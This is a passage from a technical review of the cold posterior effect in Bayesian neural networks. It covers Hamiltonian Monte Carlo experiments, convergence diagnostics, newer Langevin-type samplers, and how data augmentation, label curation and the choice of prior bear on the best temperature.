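Izmailov and colleagues used the ResNet-20 and CNN-LSTM from Wenzel and colleagues, but modified the ResNet. To keep a proper likelihood, they used no data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately. They also replaced ReLU units with a smooth alternative that raised HMC's acceptance rate. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR images, a number that divides evenly among 512 devices. They ran three chains from different random weights, discarding 50 samples from each and keeping 240. The 870 samples, including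 those discarded, took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for a network trained with SGD. Each sample took about an hour.

They also measured the harm from coarse steps in runs of 50 iterations that skipped the accept-or-reject rule. At the step size they chose, HMC would have accepted 72% of moves, and the negative log-likelihood was 0.331. With steps ten times larger, acceptance would have fallen to 22%, but the negative log-likelihood rose only to 0.341. With steps fifty times larger, it rose to 0.895.

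### Predictions at T = 1

The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption to the same images at five intensities. Every Bayesian method ran at T = 1.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
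| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| The same with momentum | 89.4% | 78.2% |
| Momentum and step-size cycles | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Momentum, cycles and preconditioning | 87.5% | 73.4% |

HMC had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than SGD, deep ensembles, mean-field inference and plain Langevin dynamics on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB reviews. Its calibration was similar to that of the other averaging methods. It also matched or beat the alternatives on five small regression datasets, except for a slightly higher squared error on one.

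HMC's lead over a deep ensemble is only about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, and the best stochastic gradient samplers, run for 10,000 epochs per chain, match HMC. Noise from small batches therefore does not have to ruin a Bayesian neural network's predictions at T = 1. The sampler with both cycles and preconditioning, which is the closest to the one Wenzel and colleagues used, did about two points worse than HMC. Wenzel and colleagues got a similar result, 87.1%, at T = 1 without augmentation or batch normalisation, so some of their shortfall probably came from the sampler.

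The SGD baseline is weak. Its 83.4% accuracy is well below the 92.2% that Wenzel and colleagues got from a ResNet-20 with augmented images, and HMC's 89.6% is also lower. Izmailov and colleagues showed that averaging over the posterior beats ordinary training under the same conditions, but they did not test it against ordinary training with all its usual techniques.

The temperature experiment was smaller than the main one. On IMDB, they ran one HMC chain of 40 samples at each of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. They did not repeat this on CIFAR-10, where the cold posterior effect had been stronger. Instead, they used Wenzel and colleagues' code and found that the effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation.

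The IMDB result matters because Wenzel and colleagues relied on this text classifier, which has a clean likelihood, when their image result without augmentation was inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues could not replicate the IMDB result. They ran the original code with its default settings and got 85.5% at T = 1, where the 2020 paper had reported about 81%.

On corrupted images, however, HMC had the lowest average accuracy of any method, and at high corruption intensities a single SGD network beat the average of 720 HMC samples. Corruption also made cooling helpful again, at least in a small network trained on handwritten digits. In that network, HMC lost accuracy much faster than SGD as noise increased at T = 1, but kept up with SGD at T = 0.001. The finding that T = 1 is best therefore applies to test data that resemble the training data. HMC did slightly better than a deep ensemble at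 recognising images from a different dataset as unfamiliar. It scored 0.857 against 0.853 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 against 0.853 for photographs of house numbers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How much the prior mattered

Izmailov and colleagues varied the variance of the Gaussian prior on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, running one chain of 40 samples for each setting. Very narrow priors hurt performance and wide ones did little harm, but every setting beat SGD. On IMDB they also tried two other prior families, with 80 samples each.

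| Prior on each weight | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | 0.317 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 0.869 | 0.024 | 0.304 |

Wenzel and colleagues had also found that the scale of the prior made little difference. They drew the opposite conclusion because their predictions at T = 1 were poor at every scale, while the other group's were good.

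Izmailov and colleagues suggest a reason for the flat results. Large weights make a classifier confident, and a flexible network can fit its training labels whatever the scale of its weights, so the data do not counteract a wide prior. Once the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, larger weights barely change them. The individual networks are then overconfident, but their averaged prediction need not be. For some test images, the probability given to the true label swung between near 1 and near 0 across successive samples in one chain.

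These experiments compare a narrow set of priors. All three families are centred on zero and treat the weights as independent, and Izmailov and colleagues chose the variance for their main runs by validation accuracy. The results show that a tuned, simple prior can work well at T = 1, but not how much better a more carefully designed prior would be.

### Did the chains reach the posterior?

All of this depends on whether the samples came from the posterior. The usual check is R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It follows some number through M chains, such as the probability of "cat" for one test image. Let W be the average variance of this number within a chain and V the variance of the chains' averages. For long chains, the version that Izmailov and colleagues used is approximately

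R-hat ≈ 1 + ((M + 1)/M) × V/W

When all the chains explore the same distribution, their averages are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. Chains stuck in different places make both V and R-hat large. With three chains, an R-hat of 1.1 means that the chains' averages typically differ by about 27% of the standard deviation within a chain.

On CIFAR-10, 91% of the predicted probabilities had an R-hat below 1.1, and on IMDB 98% did. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and ten classes, so about 9,000 probabilities did not meet that threshold. Most individual weights also had low R-hats, but some had very large ones, which means that the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. That alone doesn't discredit the results, since different weights can give the same predictions.

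The threshold is fairly lenient for the images that matter most. If the probability of the true label jumps between 0 and 1 from sample to sample, three chains that averaged 0.37, 0.50 and 0.63 for that image would have an R-hat of about 1.09 and would pass, even though their averages differ on whether the label is likely. Statisticians now tend to use a rank-based R-hat with a stricter limit of 1.01.

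Other checks were mostly reassuring. On IMDB, discarding more than ten samples did not improve predictions, and on CIFAR-10 predictions improved slowly up to about 50 discarded samples. With a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one long chain. In a toy regression problem with 120 points in three clusters, two chains gave almost identical predictions, including in the gaps between clusters.

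Yao doubted that HMC would move between modes in a network like a ResNet. Izmailov and colleagues agree that a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, but they think it may not have to. They took three samples from one chain and plotted the posterior on the plane through them. The samples appeared to sit on three separate peaks, yet the chain had travelled between them by a route outside the plane. They attribute this to large connected regions of the posterior whose networks make quite different predictions, so a chain can find varied functions without crossing a barrier.

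Each HMC chain started from a random point rather than a trained network, so the good predictions can't be a leftover from ordinary training. But Izmailov and colleagues accept that chains can agree and still miss most of the posterior probability. They claim only that they "cannot find evidence of non-mixing" in the predictions.

The evidence is stronger for small networks. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) reports starting four chains from four trained networks in different modes of the posterior. The No-U-Turn Sampler converged on both regression networks tested, judging by the estimated noise level and the test error. A newer sampler, which moves in straight lines and changes direction at random times, reached the same values from every start on the larger network, but it mixed so slowly that the researchers did not claim full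 convergence.

Nobody has run a comparable check on networks with millions of weights, and *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that researchers should stop expecting one. Many changes to a network's weights leave the posterior density unchanged, and existing convergence proofs for stochastic gradient samplers generally don't cover posteriors with this property. The paper instead proposes judging samplers by how well they describe the posterior around a given solution. Most recent samplers for large networks do work locally, which makes them practical but changes what researchers can infer about the prior from their results.

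### Samplers from 2025 and 2026

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, use a particle that always moves at the same speed. With d weights and u the direction of travel, its motion is

dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) [∇log p(w | D)/(d − 1) dt + η dW]

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of the gradient along the direction of travel, so the gradient can turn the particle but not change its speed. The number η controls how quickly random noise changes the direction. In continuous time, the particle visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability for any η, even zero, whereas the ordinary Langevin sampler must balance its noise against friction to do the same.

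The method, called MILE, first trains a deep ensemble and then starts one chain from each member. Each chain uses 50,000 steps for warmup and tuning and 10,000 more for sampling. At two gradients per step, that is 120,000 passes through the data, fewer than Izmailov and colleagues needed for two HMC samples. MILE omits the accept-or-reject rule and instead adjusts the step size to keep the energy error under a chosen limit.

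On six small regression datasets, MILE had a better log score and lower error than both the deep ensemble it started from and an ensemble of No-U-Turn chains. On the largest, MILE's sampling took 19.5 minutes, compared with 153 minutes for the No-U-Turn chains. Sommer and colleagues describe the total computation as about twice that of a deep ensemble, but across the six datasets sampling added about one to four times the ensemble's training time. Gains in classification were less consistent. The accuracy of a small convolutional network on handwritten digits rose from 95.6% to 97.0%, while that of three attention-based networks on IMDB changed by 0.2 points or less.

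*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* adapts the method to small batches and uses the batch noise to randomise the direction. This preserves the right distribution if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but in neural networks it is not. To compensate, the method rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. In a test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal noise, rescaling cut the measured bias from 0.245 to 0.038. The resulting sampler, pSMILE, also undoes any step whose energy error is unusually large. Without that safeguard, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell to chance.

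Mini-batch sampling still did worse than full-batch sampling on a dataset about the noise of aircraft wings. Full-batch MILE had a log score of 0.665 (higher is better), and an early version of pSMILE got 0.633 with the same number of passes through the data. A standard stochastic gradient sampler with momentum got only 0.177. All three started from trained networks and used the same prior, so the differences in their scores come from the inference.

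Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce batch error in another way. Their sampler, SMS-UBU, goes through the batches in a random order and then back in reverse, which cancels much of the error. The bias then shrinks with the square of the step size, rather than in proportion to it as in ordinary batch sampling. Their proof assumes a bowl-shaped landscape, which a neural network doesn't have. In a classification problem that does have one, a version with the accept-or-reject rule gave essentially the same scores but needed steps 100 times smaller.

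The table compares these samplers with the networks they set out to improve. The negative log-likelihood is for the averaged predictions.

| Sampler | Network and data | Baseline | Accuracy, baseline → sampler | Negative log-likelihood, baseline → sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILE | Convolutional, 62,000 weights, Fashion-MNIST | Deep ensemble | 91.8% → 92.5% | 0.227 → 0.216 |
| pSMILE | ResNet-18, 11.2 million, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble of 8 | 90.0% → 91.4% | 0.303 → 0.260 |
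| pSMILE | Vision transformer, 22 million, Imagenette | Deep ensemble of 4 | 76.9% → 77.3% | 0.986 → 0.771 |
| SMS-UBU | Convolutional, 73 million, CIFAR-10 | Stochastic weight averaging | 89.4% → 89.8% | 0.562 → 0.309 |

All of them nominally used a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and no tempering, the same prior and temperature that performed poorly in 2020. The predicted probabilities improved most, with smaller gains in accuracy.

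The choice of sampler made less difference than one might expect. On the ResNet-18, the cyclical Langevin sampler of Zhang and colleagues matched pSMILE, with 91.4% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.258. With a single chain and no ensemble, the Laplace approximation was slightly more accurate than pSMILE (89.2% against 88.6%), but its negative log-likelihood was much worse (0.453 against 0.355). Wenzel and colleagues' far smaller SGD network, trained with data augmentation, was more accurate than all of these baselines, so they are not especially strong.

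The SMS-UBU result says less about the standard prior than the table suggests. Stochastic weight averaging takes the mean of the weights over the last epochs of training, and Paulin and colleagues use the result, w*, as the centre of their search. They add a penalty that pulls the sampler back towards it:

‖w − w*‖² / (2ρ²), with ρ² = 1/50

This has the same effect as multiplying the prior by a Gaussian centred on w* with variance 1/50. The combined distribution has precision 1 + 50 = 51, so its variance is about 0.02 and its centre is 98% of the way from zero to w*. The sampler therefore uses a prior with about a fiftieth of the stated variance, centred close to a network already trained on the data. R-hat was close to 1 for the training loss, but all the chains it compared explored only this small region around the same w*.

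On Fashion-MNIST, Paulin and colleagues also ran two older samplers that targeted the whole posterior, using the same starting points and number of epochs as the local samplers. The older samplers did worse. They may be less accurate, or the neighbourhood of a trained network may predict better than the posterior as a whole. The second explanation would count against the prior, but the experiment does not separate the two.

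Paulin and colleagues point out that they reached 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 90 epochs, while HMC took 60 million epochs to reach 89.6%. But the difference in accuracy is about 15 test images, and their network has 73 million weights, compared with roughly 270,000 in a ResNet-20. They also kept batch normalisation, which Izmailov and colleagues had avoided.

pSMILE has no such penalty, but its chains also start at trained networks and are short. With batches of 512, the 15,000 steps on CIFAR-10 amount to about 150 epochs. The rule that undoes bad steps also keeps a chain away from regions where the simulation is difficult, whether or not they hold much probability. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* itself cautions that a high log score does not establish that the samples are faithful to the posterior. The recent results are good evidence that sampling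 from around several trained networks improves on the networks themselves. HMC from random starts is still the better evidence about the posterior under a standard prior, even though it comes from much smaller networks.

### The cost of sampling, and the objections

Sommer and Rügamer argued in 2026 that sampling is now competitive with optimisation in compute and should become the main approach to Bayesian deep learning. In their most direct comparison, on the aircraft-wing data with a network of three 16-unit layers, one chain of 1,000 samples matched the log score of a deep ensemble of 35 networks. The chain took less time than the ensemble, even when the networks were trained in parallel. They also collect results for larger networks, including those in the table above. They attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and regard the standard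 Gaussian prior as a reasonable default.

The parity they describe applies to training, but every prediction requires a pass through each sampled network. They estimate that prediction can therefore take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They propose storing all the samples and then compressing them into a smaller set, but present this as a research agenda rather than a finished method.

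Sommer and Rügamer also answer several objections. They agree that variational and Laplace methods fit more easily into the way people already train networks, and attribute this to a lack of good software and shared tuning advice for sampling. To the objection that approximate methods will always scale at least as well, they reply that better predictions are worth having when the methods need similar amounts of computation. They also accept that nobody can be sure a sampler has converged, and base their argument on its results.

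Some critics prefer approximations that provably recover certain features of the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer answer that the proofs rely on assumptions that fail when a posterior has many modes. The objection is fair, but it also applies to samplers, since the error bound for SMS-UBU assumes a landscape with a single minimum.

The remaining objections concern very large models. Sommer and Rügamer think that any organisation able to train a model the size of GPT-5 could store several copies of it, and that others could limit sampling to a small part of the weights. They are less sure that sampling would help with open-ended text, where many continuations are reasonable however well the model has learned the language. They expect more benefit when a language model acts as a classifier, as in medical triage. One study they cite sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 model.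 The model's score for detecting unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but its loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40.

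## Data augmentation and label quality as a third explanation

Wenzel and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped their training images (data augmentation), but Izmailov and colleagues did not augment the data in their HMC runs. Augmentation interferes with the likelihood, which is a third explanation for poor results at T = 1.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the augmentation explanation using the code, sampler and ResNet-20 from Wenzel and colleagues. They ran the network on CIFAR-10 at two temperatures, with and without augmentation, and repeated each setting with filter response normalisation in place of batch normalisation.

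| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 → T = 0.1 | Negative log-likelihood, T = 1 → T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | on | 87.5% → 91.1% | 0.376 → 0.282 |
| Filter response | on | 85.5% → 89.6% | 0.434 → 0.317 |
| Batch | off | 86.9% → 85.2% | 0.401 → 0.479 |
| Filter response | off | 84.3% → 80.8% | 0.471 → 0.574 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it by two to three and a half points without it. The prior and the sampler were the same in every row, so neither can fully explain the gain. Augmentation usually helps a lot, but it improved the accuracy of the Bayesian posterior (T = 1) by only 0.5 and 1.2 points, compared with 5.9 and 8.8 points at T = 0.1.

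Each figure comes from a single chain, and two temperatures are too few to locate the best one. But Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tried six temperatures from 0.001 to 1 without augmentation in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, and found T = 1 close to the best on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

### Why altered copies break the likelihood

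With augmentation on, the sampler draws a fresh altered copy of an image every time the image comes up, and uses the log-probability of the label for that copy. Over a long run the random draws average out. If an image x has K possible copies t₁(x), …, t_K(x), the sampler in effect replaces log p(y | x, w) with

(1/K) Σⱼ log p(y | tⱼ(x), w)

The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the K probabilities. The label probabilities in a likelihood must sum to one, but these geometric means generally don't. Suppose there are two classes and two copies, and the network predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for one copy and 0.5 and 0.5 for the other. The geometric means are 0.67 and 0.22, which sum to 0.89. The sum is one only when the network makes the same prediction for every copy, so it depends on the weights, as it does for a tempered likelihood. The average is therefore not the log-probability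 of any label, as Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*.

The same formula shows how augmentation can undercount the data. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) observe in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that when an image has K augmented copies, each copy's likelihood enters the posterior raised to the power 1/K. If an image had 100 copies and the network's predictions for them were unrelated, each copy would act like a separate image with a hundredth of its proper weight, and cooling to T = 1/100 would restore the full weight. If the copies were identical, their weights would add up to one label and no correction would be needed. Real flips and crops fall between these cases, so the best temperature should lie between 1/K and 1 and should fall as the alterations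 become more varied.

Kapoor and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 needed lower temperatures as data augmentation became more extensive. With flips alone, which give two versions of each image, the test log-likelihood was best at a temperature of 1. Random crops, which give roughly 100 versions, needed a temperature between 0.01 and 0.1. AugMix, which combines many kinds of distortion, needed 0.0001 or lower.

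Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, solved the intermediate case exactly for a simple problem, estimating the mean of some numbers whose variance σ² is known. They make B copies of each number by adding noise of variance s². Copies of the same number share its error, so they are correlated. An analyst who treats them all as independent will be overconfident, but can recover the correct posterior exactly by tempering the likelihood at

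T* = (s² + Bσ²) / (s² + σ²)

With ten copies and s² = σ², T* is 5.5, so the ten copies carry as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. T* is above 1 because the formula starts from a posterior that counts every copy in full. The usual sampler gives each copy a weight of 1/B, so the equivalent temperature there is T*/B = 0.55, which is below 1 and consistent with the need for cooling in the experiments.

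The theory predicts that cooling shouldn't help much if a network's output hardly changes when an image is flipped or rotated, because the copies then add almost nothing. Bachmann and colleagues tested this with group convolutions, which build in this insensitivity by applying each filter in several orientations. When they added 90-degree rotations to the flips and crops, the best temperature fell considerably for an ordinary ResNet-20 but barely moved for the group-convolution version. In an even less sensitive network, trained only on flips and 90-degree rotations, the usual T = 1 did almost as well as the best temperature. Cooling was needed again when they added a random 10-degree rotation, to which this network is sensitive. This is the most specific evidence for the augmentation account, because a known property of the network could be used to predict how much cooling it would need.

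Bachmann and colleagues also found the same best temperature whether they tempered the likelihood alone or cooled the whole posterior, and took this as strong evidence that the likelihood is the problem. I think it is weaker evidence than that, because with a Gaussian prior the two procedures differ only in the width of the prior, so the result shows that the width mattered little.

### Valid likelihoods for altered images

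If the invalid likelihood fully explained the poor results, a valid one should fix them. Nabarro and colleagues built two valid likelihoods. One averages the network's predicted probabilities over the copies of an image, and the other averages the logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities. Both give probabilities that sum to one, but they can differ sharply when the network's outputs vary between copies. For example, if a two-class network produces logits of 10 and −10 for one copy and −1 and 1 for another, the averaged logits are 4.5 and −4.5, which gives the first class a probability above 99.9%. Averaging the probabilities gives it about 56%.

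An image usually has too many possible augmented copies to average over, so Nabarro and colleagues used eight random copies at a time, which gives a lower bound on the exact log-likelihood. In a second version, they fixed eight augmentations before training, which made the calculation exact. They then sampled the posterior of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The cold posterior effect was nearly absent without augmentation and clear with standard augmentation. It also persisted in three of the four versions with a valid likelihood. The fourth, which averaged logits over fixed augmentations, did not show the effect but predicted much worse than the others.

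Nabarro and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion to Izmailov and colleagues. Augmentation improves predictions, so a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth. They suggest that the absence of the effect without augmentation is an artefact of using the wrong model.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since nobody labels a photograph by considering all its possible crops. They argue that a need for cooling is the sign of a wrong model, so the lack of that need can't be one too. Bachmann and colleagues object that the averaging model gets the order of events backwards, because the altered copies come from the original image. Both objections are reasonable, but neither group showed that a better likelihood for augmented data removes the effect in a real network. Kapoor and colleagues derived such a likelihood and found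 that it was much harder to sample from and gave no significant benefit.

Cooling still helped with both of Nabarro and colleagues' likelihoods, so making the probabilities sum to one is not enough to remove its benefit. Both likelihoods also treat each image as exactly one labelled example, however many augmented copies it has, and perhaps that is too little evidence.

### What an agreed label is worth

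Aitchison suggests that the standard likelihood might be wrong because of how images get into a dataset. The creator of CIFAR-10 told annotators to leave out doubtful images, and the creators of ImageNet required several annotators to agree. Suppose S annotators label each image independently, and an image enters the dataset only if they all choose the same label. If the network gives a label probability p for a single annotator, the probability that all S choose it is p^S. The standard likelihood uses p, and replacing it with p^S is the same as tempering the likelihood at T = 1/S.

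Three annotators all label a photograph "cat", and the only other possible label is "dog". Network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and network B gives it 0.6.

| Event | Probability under A | Probability under B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator says "cat" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| All three say "cat" | 0.729 | 0.216 | 3.4 |
| All three agree on either label | 0.730 | 0.280 | 2.6 |
| They say "cat", given that they agree | 0.999 | 0.771 | 1.3 |

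The standard likelihood favours A by a factor of 1.5, and the likelihood for curated data favours it by 3.4. Most of the 3.4 comes from the annotators agreeing at all. If the photograph were ambiguous, as B predicts, they would probably have disagreed and it would not be in the dataset. An image's presence in a curated dataset is therefore evidence, even before we see the label, that the network should be confident about it.

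A complete model would also include the rejected images, from which the network can learn where to be unsure. These images are usually lost, and a cold posterior leaves them out, so Aitchison expected the best temperature to be only roughly 1/S. In simulations with a Gaussian process, T = 1 was best when the model used the rejected images, and about the best when they were left out of training but included in the test. The best temperature fell roughly as 1/S only when they were left out of both. Some of the benefit of cooling therefore comes from the test set, which, like the training set, contains only easy images, so sharper predictions score better on it.

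Aitchison then tested the idea on real data, starting with CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people relabelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and were unanimous on almost half. He trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on the usual training set. Cooling helped much less with all of the roughly 50 labels per image than with the original single labels. In Galaxy Zoo 2, where volunteers classify pictures of galaxies, cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the galaxies with the most agreement, but by only about 20% on a random selection. Finally, adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels weakened the cold posterior effect, and adding enough of them reversed it.

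Noci and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10H experiment and found that human labels were not needed to remove the cold posterior effect. It also disappeared when they took the single labels, moved a tenth of the probability to other classes and multiplied the likelihood by 50. With human labels, ten per image were enough to make T = 1 or higher the best temperature. So the number of annotators does not determine the best temperature, as Aitchison had already acknowledged, and any sufficiently heavy likelihood removes the effect.

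They also found that the code Aitchison used applies data augmentation, as did the galaxy experiment, which used random rotations of up to 360 degrees. The heavier likelihood may therefore have been compensating for augmentation. Turning augmentation off doesn't change how carefully CIFAR-10 was curated, yet T = 1 is then close to the best temperature. This is hard to reconcile with curation being the main cause of the effect on that dataset.

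### Classifiers that expect noisy labels

Curation is only one reason why labels might be cleaner than a model assumes. A regression model has an explicit noise setting, but a standard classifier doesn't, and its assumptions about label errors follow from the prior and likelihood together. Adlam and colleagues measured these assumptions as the probability that a second label for the same image would differ from the first. For a two-class model with a very wide Gaussian prior on its outputs (variance 1,000), this probability was 2% at T = 1 and about 0.4% at T = 0.01. Narrower priors imply more disagreement between the labels.

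They also reproduced the cold posterior effect without any network weights. An infinitely wide network with random Gaussian weights behaves as a Gaussian process, and they classified CIFAR-10 images with the process that corresponds to two hidden layers. Temperatures below 1 improved both accuracy and log-likelihood. The sampler, elliptical slice sampling, has no small-batch noise and no step size, so this is good evidence that the effect does not require a faulty stochastic gradient sampler.

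Kapoor and colleagues work through a problem with 100 classes. Suppose that before any data arrive, every set of class probabilities for an image is equally likely. After one label, the expected probability of that label is 2/101, or about 2%. Tempering at T = 0.01 counts the label 100 times, and the expected probability rises to

(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T) = 101/200 = 50.5%

where C is the number of classes. Real priors on weights are not uniform over predictions, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't describe any particular network.

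The best temperature changed with the amount of label noise added to CIFAR-10 and to Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. A prior that favours confident predictions on the training images removed the cold posterior effect with augmentation still on.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that when labels are clean, a cold posterior can represent our beliefs more accurately than T = 1. This is sound for moderate temperatures, but the best temperature in their CIFAR-10 experiment was 0.001, which counts each label a thousand times. Few people would consider one CIFAR-10 label to be as strong evidence as matching labels from a thousand independent annotators. Aitchison, who also defends tempering, warns that needing very strong tempering may indicate a problem with the inference or the prior.

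### One cause at a time

Noci and colleagues tested whether curation, data augmentation and the prior could each produce the cold posterior effect on its own. They used Wenzel and colleagues' sampler and, in most experiments, a ResNet-20 with an N(0, 1) prior. To measure the effect, they divided the test loss at the best temperature by the loss at T = 1, so a ratio of 1 means no effect and lower ratios mean a stronger one.

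To simulate curation, they trained a network on part of the SVHN data and used its predicted probabilities to draw several labels for each remaining image. They kept an image only if all its labels matched. Curating only the training set did not produce the cold posterior effect, but curating the test set as well did, which agrees with Aitchison's simulations. Data augmentation alone also produced the effect on both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

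To test the prior, Noci and colleagues shrank the dataset to give the prior more influence, as Wenzel and colleagues had done. They trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096, without augmentation and with the same number of gradient steps each time. They found no cold posterior effect on the full dataset, but it appeared on the subsets and grew stronger as the subsets got smaller. They call this a strong indication that the prior is at fault.

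Experiments that shrink the dataset are weak evidence that the prior causes the effect. Subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and the IMDB reviews showed the effect too, but subsets of CIFAR-10 showed almost none with the same network and prior. A likelihood that gives each label too little weight should also do more harm when labels are scarce, so shrinking the dataset doesn't isolate the prior. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a prior on the weights also carries assumptions about label noise, so all three causes may act through the same mechanism.

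A toy experiment gives stronger evidence against the prior. Noci and colleagues drew points from two overlapping Gaussian clusters, for which the best boundary is a straight line, and sampled a small network's posterior with full-batch gradients. Cooling helped more as the dataset shrank. With 32 points, the boundary was more convoluted at T = 1 than at T = 0.01. The experiment used no augmentation or curation, and the network could represent the true class probabilities, so the likelihood was not the cause. The most likely explanation is that the prior put too much weight on functions more complicated than the true one.

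### Underfitting

In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Yijie Zhang and colleagues prove that these cases have something in common. Write λ for 1/T and ℓ(w) for the log-likelihood of the training data. The tempered posterior is proportional to exp(λℓ(w)) p(w), and differentiating its average log-likelihood gives

d/dλ E[ℓ(w)] = Var[ℓ(w)]

A variance is never negative, so lowering the temperature improves the average fit to the training data or leaves it unchanged. Under the cold posterior effect, a temperature slightly below 1 also improves predictions on new data. When both improve, another distribution over the weights does better than the Bayesian posterior on both the training data and new data, which Zhang and colleagues call underfitting. The cold posterior effect therefore cannot occur without underfitting.

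This is nearly true by definition and doesn't explain what causes the underfitting, but it rules out a wrong prior or likelihood that makes a model overfit as the cause of the effect. When a model overfits for that reason, a warm posterior can help, as Peter Grünwald and colleagues found in regressions that wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere. Underfitting is also consistent with the results on augmentation, since Kapoor and colleagues found that augmented networks fit the original training images worse across a wide range of temperatures.

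An inaccurate sampler can underfit too. Izmailov and colleagues expect small-batch noise and the lack of an accept-or-reject step to spread the samples more widely than the true posterior. Cooling can therefore compensate for a bad sampler as well as a bad prior or likelihood.

This weakens the 2020 argument by elimination, in which Wenzel and colleagues doubted that the likelihood was to blame because ordinary training uses the same one successfully. Ordinary training looks only for a peak, and multiplying the log-likelihood by a constant moves that peak in the same way as changing the weight decay, which practitioners tune anyway. Tuning the weight decay doesn't correct a posterior average in the same way, because the posterior's spread also depends on how heavily the likelihood weights the data. Aitchison's results fit this explanation. When a standard prior fixed the weight decay in a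 ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, tempering gave very large gains even without sampling or averaging.

If the likelihood under-counts the data, even a perfectly accurate sampler will predict badly at T = 1, and a reasonable prior will look harmful because the data get too little weight to outweigh it. Comparing priors under augmentation then partly measures which prior happens to compensate for the under-counting. Turning augmentation off gives a cleaner test, but of a less accurate classifier. In Izmailov and colleagues' ablation, the best accuracy without augmentation was 86.9%, against 91.1% for the cooled network with it.

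## Experiments that change the prior

Wenzel and colleagues blamed the prior without finding a better one. A more direct test is to replace the prior, keep the sampler fixed and check whether predictions at T = 1 improve. Researchers who have run such tests often disagree about whether the prior matters, partly because they may mean its scale, its family or its structure. The scale is the prior's width. The family is the shape of the distribution for a single weight, such as a Gaussian or something with heavier tails. The structure is how the weights differ from or depend on one another, for example through correlations between neighbouring weights. The standard prior fixes all three, and the experimental results differ for each.

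### What trained weights look like

Few people have beliefs about individual weights, so in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Vincent Fortuin, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues examined the weights of trained networks. They trained a three-layer fully connected network and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, all using SGD without weight decay so that no prior would shape the result.

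The weights of the fully connected network had heavier tails than a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with distance from zero, fitted them better. If the network's roughly 89,000 weights came from a Gaussian, we would expect 0.05 weights to lie more than five standard deviations from zero. With a Laplace distribution of the same variance, we would expect about 76.

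The convolutional networks used filters of three by three weights, and neighbouring weights in a filter tended to have similar values. In the ResNet-20, these correlations appeared in every layer and grew stronger towards the output. Weights in the small convolutional network and the early ResNet layers also had heavy-tailed distributions, while those in the later ResNet layers were close to Gaussian.

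These measurements suggested two kinds of prior. For heavy tails, Fortuin and colleagues tried the Laplace distribution and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. For convolutional filters, they tried a Gaussian in which the covariance of two weights in the same filter depends on the distance d between their positions:

cov = σ² exp(−d/λ), with σ = λ = 1

Adjacent weights then have a correlation of 0.37, and weights in opposite corners have one of 0.06.

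Choosing a prior from weights fitted to MNIST and then testing it on MNIST uses the data twice. Fortuin and colleagues reply that they took only the general shape of the distribution from those weights. The heavy-tailed priors also helped fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures they did not use in their weight measurements.

### Heavy tails and correlated filters

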